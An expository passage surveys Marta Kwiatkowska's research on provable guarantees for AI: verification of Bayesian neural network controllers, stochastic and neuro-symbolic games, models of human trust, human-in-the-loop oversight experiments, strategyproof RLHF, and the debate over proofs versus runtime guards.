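Each decision a vehicle makes changes the situation for the next. In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that must reach a goal within a fixed number of steps without hitting an obstacle. A Bayesian neural network, trained on observed movements, predicts the agent's next position and speed from its current position, its current speed and the force it applies.

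The calculation works backwards from the goal, as PRISM does, but the states are continuous, so the researchers divided them into small cells. Cells inside the goal get the value 1 and unsafe cells get 0. For any other cell, the algorithm looks for boxes of weights that move every point of the cell into cells that already have a good bound. If such boxes have posterior probability 0.95, and the cells they lead to have bounds of at least 0.9, the new bound is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, less a small deduction for random noise.

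The researchers also used the same calculation to choose actions. At each cell they tried 100 forces and kept the one with the best guarantee. They compared the resulting strategy with one from ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards progress towards the goal and penalises closeness to obstacles. The network had 50 hidden neurons, and the agent's state consisted of two coordinates and two speeds.

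| Layout | Success in simulation, learned → synthesised | Average guaranteed probability, learned → synthesised |
|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | 79% → 94% | 0.21 → 0.79 |
| Three obstacles | 81% → 94% | 0.19 → 0.60 |
| Zigzag between five obstacles | 82% → 100% | 0.19 → 0.71 |

The synthesised strategy improved the guarantees much more than the success rates. In the zigzag layout, the share of cells with any guarantee rose from 19% to 91%. The learned strategy also succeeded less often, but much of its shortfall was in what could be proved about it.

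Certification over 50 steps took about six hours on 90 processor cores, and synthesis took eight. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so this method cannot yet handle the environments used in current reinforcement learning research.

The guarantees also depend heavily on the method used to approximate the posterior. For the learned strategy in the first layout, the average bound was 0.21 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.40 with variational inference. Variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty, so its higher bound does not show that the agent was safer. The guarantees also assume that the model draws new weights at every step. Errors about the vehicle's brakes are therefore independent between steps, even though a real vehicle has the same brakes throughout the journey.

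### Agents that move at the same time

All these calculations involve only one decision-maker. The group's tool PRISM-games analyses stochastic games, in which several agents choose actions and chance partly determines what happens next. Early versions required the agents to take turns. Version 3.0, released in 2020, added support for simultaneous moves and for equilibria between agents whose goals are not directly opposed.

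Consider again a sender with two channels, which work with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and add a jammer that can block one of them. If the jammer sees the sender's choice first, it always blocks that channel and the message never gets through. If they choose at the same time, the sender can randomise. Let p be the probability of using the first channel. The message gets through with probability 0.8(1 − p) if the jammer blocks that channel, and 0.9p if it blocks the other. The sender wants to make the smaller of these as large as possible, which is a linear program:

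maximise v, subject to v ≤ 0.9p, v ≤ 0.8(1 − p) and 0 ≤ p ≤ 1.

The solution is p ≈ 0.47 and v ≈ 0.424. The sender uses the better channel slightly less than half the time, because the jammer has more reason to block it. With more attempts, the program solves one such problem per state, working backwards. This procedure, called value iteration, gives 0.668 for two attempts and 0.808 for three.

The sender can rely on these values whatever the jammer does. Two drivers at a junction both want to avoid a crash, so treating them as opponents would be too pessimistic. In a Nash equilibrium, neither driver can do better by changing strategy alone. There may be several equilibria, and PRISM-games can look for one with the highest total benefit. This guarantee is weaker than the sender's because it holds only if both drivers follow that equilibrium, and the calculation gives them no reason to choose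 the same one.

### Games with neural perception

Rui Yan, Gabriel Santos, Norman, Parker and Kwiatkowska combined the two halves of the project in neuro-symbolic games. These are stochastic games whose agents perceive their environment through a neural network and act by explicit rules. The network converts the continuous environment into one of a few percepts, such as "near" or "far". The agent chooses an action based on its percept and internal state, and the environment then changes according to a user-supplied model.

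There are infinitely many environment states, so an algorithm cannot solve a separate linear program for each. Preimage computation makes the problem finite by grouping the states into regions. Suppose a car's network should report "near" within 10 metres of a crossing, but after training it does so within 10.4 metres. Preimage computation finds the boundary at 10.4 metres and divides the road there. If the car advances 3 metres per step, its next percept will be "near" whenever it is now within 13.4 metres, so the next round of the calculation adds a boundary there. Under suitable conditions on the model, the value is constant within each region, so one linear program per region is enough.

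Value iteration repeats this, splitting regions as it goes. Future rewards count for less at each step, so later rounds change the values less and the calculation converges. But the number of regions can grow quickly, particularly with several agents and many actions.

The group tried the approach on car parking, where a network maps a vehicle's coordinates to a grid cell. Unlike a strategy computed for a perfect grid, the synthesised strategy accounts for slight errors in the cell boundaries the network has learned. The example is far simpler than real parking, since the network receives coordinates instead of camera images and the model specifies exactly how the vehicle moves.

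In a second case, a car approaches a pedestrian who may cross the road. The car has only partial information. It estimates the pedestrian's intention with a neural network and must keep a belief, a probability distribution over the possible situations. The algorithm represents this belief as a set of weighted points and gradually tightens lower and upper bounds on the value of the game.

To make this case tractable, the researchers assumed that the other player has full information. This gives a pedestrian an unrealistic advantage, since real pedestrians do not know what a car's software believes. When the pedestrian is modelled as an opponent, the assumption is cautious, because a strategy that works for the car against a fully informed opponent also works against a less informed one. It does not protect against errors in the model of how pedestrians can move or of what the network will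 report when they are in view.

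## Studies of people, and Kwiatkowska's public remarks on trust

People make mistakes, feel guilty and trust strangers, and a robot that works among them has to allow for this. A neuro-symbolic game does not, because it treats a pedestrian as a player who always picks the best available action. FUN2MODEL therefore also developed models of human decisions and ran experiments with human participants.

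### The trust game

Economists study trust with a simple game. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) uses a version in which Alice starts with 10 dollars and Bob with 5. Alice can invest her money with Bob or withhold it. If she invests, Bob can share the proceeds or keep them.

Suppose investing turns their 15 dollars into 40. If Bob cares only about money, he keeps all 40 dollars, because sharing would leave him with 20. Alice can foresee this, so she withholds. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, and it leaves the pair with 15 dollars instead of 40.

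People often behave differently. Maciej Olejnik's doctoral thesis, *Modelling human-like decision making and social trust using probabilistic programming* (2022), which Kwiatkowska supervised, models why. Players in the model have mental goals as well as physical ones, and they consider their own and other people's emotions. They are also imperfectly rational, so they usually, but not always, choose the better action. In the standard formula for this, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λu), where u is the action's value to the player and λ measures how rational the player is.

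For example, if guilt would feel as bad to Bob as losing 25 dollars, keeping the money is worth 15 dollars to him and sharing is worth 20. With λ = 0.2, he shares with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. With λ = 0 he chooses at random, and with a very large λ he almost always shares. If Alice cares only about her expected money, she should invest when she believes the probability that Bob will share is above one half. Her trust in Bob is this kind of belief, and it changes as she watches him play.

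Olejnik's software can simulate such players, or work backwards from observed choices to estimate what a player is like. To test it, he had people play the trust game against a bot, with the roles of investor and investee assigned at random. According to CORDIS, the bot's decisions also came from the cognitive model. The model predicted people's behaviour as well as the best existing methods, and in some circumstances better.

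This result concerns prediction in a game about money, which is different from predicting how much a driver will rely on a car. A psychological model also gives weaker assurance than a worst-case analysis, because the guarantee fails if people don't behave as the model predicts. A strategy that is safe whatever pedestrians do doesn't depend on such a model, but it may be too cautious to be useful. Relying on the cognitive model can make the strategy less cautious.

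Later work under the grant applied similar ideas to robots. According to CORDIS, this work produced a method for planning a robot's movements that accounts for human trust, and another for reaching goals even when people and robots act with a "trembling hand", meaning they sometimes do something other than what they intended.

### People who check an algorithm's decisions

A common safeguard for automated decisions is to give a person the final say. Kwiatkowska and seven co-authors tested this safeguard in *Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences* (Dores Cruz, Starke and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 5,798 participants made 115,960 decisions. The scenarios imitated real welfare decisions, in which locals and immigrants were candidates for financial support and participants could correct an algorithm's errors.

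Participants did not reliably correct the errors and sometimes added to them. Their political preferences influenced the kinds of errors they made. Rewarding accuracy or clarifying the instructions reduced their error rate, but it remained higher than the algorithm's.

Human review can increase errors. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 10% of cases, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but also overturns a tenth of its correct decisions. The final error rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 14%. If the algorithm were wrong in 30% of cases, the same reviewer would reduce the error rate to 22%. Whether review helps therefore depends on how accurate the algorithm already is, so the experiments don't show that human review is useless everywhere. Dores Cruz and colleagues conclude only that it is no "silver-bullet solution across settings". The work was on the programme of a social psychology meeting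 in June 2026, according to the University of Kent's *Social Psychology of AI Preconference Full Programme* (2026).

### People who misreport their preferences

People also shape AI systems during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use for chatbots among other things, people compare pairs of outputs and the system learns to produce what they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which Kwiatkowska co-wrote, examines what happens if some of these people misreport their preferences to get their way. The paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, is a mathematical study of human incentives, not an experiment.

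An example from the paper shows why people can benefit from lying. Ana cares only about an output's accuracy and Ben only about its brevity. Output A scores ½ on both, while output B scores ¾ on accuracy and 0 on brevity. If both are honest, A has a total value of ½ + ½ = 1 and B has ¾, so a method that maximises total value chooses A.

Now Ana pretends to dislike brevity as much as she likes accuracy. Her reported value for A falls to ½ − ½ = 0, while her value for B stays at ¾. The reported totals are now ½ for A and ¾ for B, so the method chooses B. Ana's true value rises from ½ to ¾, and Ben's falls from ½ to 0.

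Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that people can benefit from lying in this way under two recent methods for combining feedback from different people. Under one of these methods, a single dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. With k people, however, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value in the worst case. The proof uses a theorem from voting theory that a strategyproof voting rule must either always obey one particular voter, which can leave everyone else with nothing, or always choose between the same two options.

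The researchers avoided this result by adding an assumption, roughly that the system can adjust each feature of its outputs independently of the others. They then proposed an algorithm with three steps:

1. Estimate from each person's n comparisons how much weight that person gives to each feature, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature, and consider every median that the margins of error allow.
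3. Choose the behaviour whose value is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

Using the median limits how much people can change the result by exaggerating. If three people give a feature weights of 2, 5 and 6, the median is 5. If the person who gave 6 claims 100 instead, the median is still 5, but the average rises from 4.3 to 35.7.

Because the weights are only estimates, some incentive to lie remains. With probability at least 1 − δ, a person's gain from misreporting is at most

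C · κ · √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where C is a constant, d is the number of features, and κ is larger when the comparisons cover the system's possible behaviours less well. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit.

This reduces the average value, and the bound on the loss has two parts. The first is proportional to √(d log(k/δ)/k). It arises because the median differs from the average, and it shrinks only if more people take part. The second comes from estimation errors and is proportional to k√((d + log(k/δ))/n), so it grows with the number of people. If that number doubles, each person must make about four times as many comparisons to keep this part from growing. The factor of k remains even if everyone has identical preferences.

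The theorem also assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. Chatbot developers usually train a neural network to predict preferences, and the network learns its own features, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave more complicated preferences to future work.

### Self-driving cars, 2017 to 2019

Kwiatkowska spoke about trust at a conference in Cambridge in November 2017, before the grant began. She defined it as one party's willingness to be exposed to the effects of another's actions, expecting the other to do something important even if nobody is watching or controlling them. According to Science in Poland's *Will we trust autonomous cars?*, she asked whether a car that cannot brake in time should hit a group of pedestrians or steer into a tree and sacrifice its passenger. She also asked when a car should distrust its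 driver, since some drivers test their cars by giving them foolish commands.

Verification might prove that a car follows a rule about when to swerve, but people still have to choose the rule. Kwiatkowska told the conference that progress would need social scientists and people who influence policy as well as engineers.

That winter, in *Are we safe in self-driving cars?*, an article for her department's magazine, Kwiatkowska called the safety of AI systems "the most pertinent challenge facing us today". Her example was a photograph of a red traffic light in Oxford. A widely used object detector classified the light as an oven after 11 white pixels were added, and it made the same kind of mistake on printed copies photographed from several angles.

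In her 2018 Milner Lecture at the Royal Society, Kwiatkowska made the case for proof. In a later version of the lecture, *When to trust a self-driving car* (Kwiatkowska, 2019), her example of a probabilistic guarantee was that the probability of a car crashing in the next hour is below 0.001. The figure is only an illustration, since a car that just met it could crash about once every thousand hours. After presenting her group's methods, she showed a slide that read "So have we solved the problem?" and then one listing what was still missing, including ways to reason about trust, moral decisions and accountability. Even merging into traffic depends on social signals between drivers. She also warned that people may trust robots too little as well as too much.

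In the same lecture, Kwiatkowska described an attack that used a model of people. Her group had studied a wristband that identifies its wearer by heartbeat. The researchers used a model built from 41 volunteers' data to generate artificial heart signals, and impersonated wearers with 80% success.

When she won the ERC grant, Kwiatkowska said that she was "amazed" and that it would let her concentrate on the safety and robustness of AI, according to the University of Oxford. She said these topics mattered because AI systems were being widely deployed. In October 2019, the month the project started, she wrote in the abstract of her conference talk *When to trust AI* that adversarial examples raised concerns about whether the technology was ready for widespread deployment.

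She has also taken part in policy discussions as a member of the Responsible AI working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, and of a Royal Society group on digital technology and the planet.

### The case for guarantees, and its limits

By 2023 the public had taken up ChatGPT, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang cited it and Tesla's cars as evidence of enthusiasm for AI. They warned that a "rushed roll-out" could cause harm and that people naturally tend to trust automation too much. Their central claim was that AI needs provable guarantees on critical decisions if people are to trust it in high-stakes situations. Kwiatkowska had argued the same in 2019, and did so again in a May 2025 lecture at the Dutch research institute CWI, *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025).

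Kwiatkowska argues that high accuracy can mislead because a network's failures lie among inputs that nobody has tried. Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend certification only for safety- or security-critical uses, because it takes so much computation, and suggest less demanding, approximate methods for other uses.

Trust also needs accountability. In the slides for her 2023 talk in Warsaw, Kwiatkowska compared AI with early motor cars, which people could trust only once both the vehicles and the regulations were fit for purpose. If an automated decision causes harm, investigators need evidence of why the system made it. Standard explanation tools highlight the parts of the input that seem to matter, but a small change elsewhere in the input may still reverse the decision. Her group's method instead finds a set of features that guarantees the decision. For the sentence "Is delighted by the beautiful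 weather", the explanation is the word "delighted". If that word stays, the network classifies the sentence as positive under any permitted change to the other words, which also shows that the classifier is crude.

Kwiatkowska openly acknowledges several weaknesses in her approach:

- **Scale.** In 2017 she named this as the chief obstacle to proving self-driving cars safe. In 2023 she and Zhang still described certification as limited to "low-dimensional models", and in 2025 she listed complex architectures among the major challenges. Verifiers have improved greatly in the meantime, as the competition results show, but networks have also grown.
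- **Pixel-level properties.** Most certificates cover small numerical changes to an input, whereas a driver has to cope with changes in lighting or moving objects. Language has the same problem. Kwiatkowska and Zhang cite a study from her group in which models trained to withstand the substitution of individual words were still vulnerable to changes in syntax and meaning. They call for tests of whether models can handle negation and sarcasm.
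- **Uptake.** In 2025 she said that the use of certification was "lagging behind" as models became more complex, and that the AI community focused on performance.
- **Wider assurance.** Her talks in both 2023 and 2025 concluded that verification is not enough without integrated processes for validation and safety assurance.

Kwiatkowska also said in 2025 that AI systems would probably need humans to be involved in decisions and should act as assistants. The welfare experiments complicate this advice because they show that a human reviewer can add errors, so an assurance process would need evidence about the reviewer as well as the network.

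### Guards instead of proofs

Some safety engineers doubt that anyone can give adequate assurance for a learned component. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts from the standard for passenger aircraft, which allows about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing alone cannot establish such a rate. If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about even. A billion hours of testing would take one aircraft more than 100,000 years.

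Engineers overcome this by understanding how the system works. If they have good reasons to think it contains no dangerous faults, n hours without failure can justify confidence in about 10n more. But that confidence requires near-complete understanding of the critical components, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They prefer to surround the learned component with simpler systems that can take over when it malfunctions, ending with conventionally built parts that engineers can fully assure.

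This is a serious objection to relying on certificates of local robustness, since even thousands of them would leave most possible inputs uncovered.

But a guard that stops a car for pedestrians has to detect pedestrians, and the best detectors are neural networks. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this and conclude that both approaches are needed, with a range of combinations between them. A proof about the network inside a guard could therefore still be valuable.

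Kwiatkowska did not mention their report in her 2025 lecture, but her work already includes guards. In 2017 she wrote that systems that keep learning in use would need their safety monitored and enforced while they run. In the lecture she also described a robot that moves through a crowd using a learned predictor of where pedestrians will go. The method uses the predictor's past errors to set a safety margin, without trying to prove the predictor correct. For example, if 95% of past errors were below 0.6 metres, the robot could treat everything within 0.6 metres of a predicted position as occupied. A "shield" then blocks any action that would break the safety requirement. Kwiatkowska reported that the method meets any chosen probability of safety and outperformed earlier methods on real data. The guarantee is statistical, and the robot still has to perceive where the pedestrians are now.

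### Language models and catastrophic risk

Kwiatkowska's work on large language models has mostly involved testing them, as in the study of code understanding with Orvalho, or studying how people train them, as in the work on human feedback. CORDIS also lists a paper with Orvalho on using a language model to translate Python programs into C so that an existing verifier can check them. None of these three papers certifies a language model itself.

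Kwiatkowska's keynote at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) in October 2025 was titled "Provably Robust Artificial Intelligence? A Formal Methods Perspective". In the abstract, on ECAI's *Keynote Speakers* page, she listed poisoned training data and strategic behaviour as threats alongside adversarial examples, and described formal methods as "well placed to provide the needed assurance".

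In these talks and articles, she discusses harms including road accidents, unsafe medical advice and unfair decisions. She does not discuss human extinction or AI systems escaping human control there, so the talks and articles don't show how likely she thinks either is. The project's description, however, goes beyond today's systems and aims at "strong AI" that matches human intelligence. According to CORDIS, such AI will need provable guarantees of correct behaviour to be safe, robust and fair.
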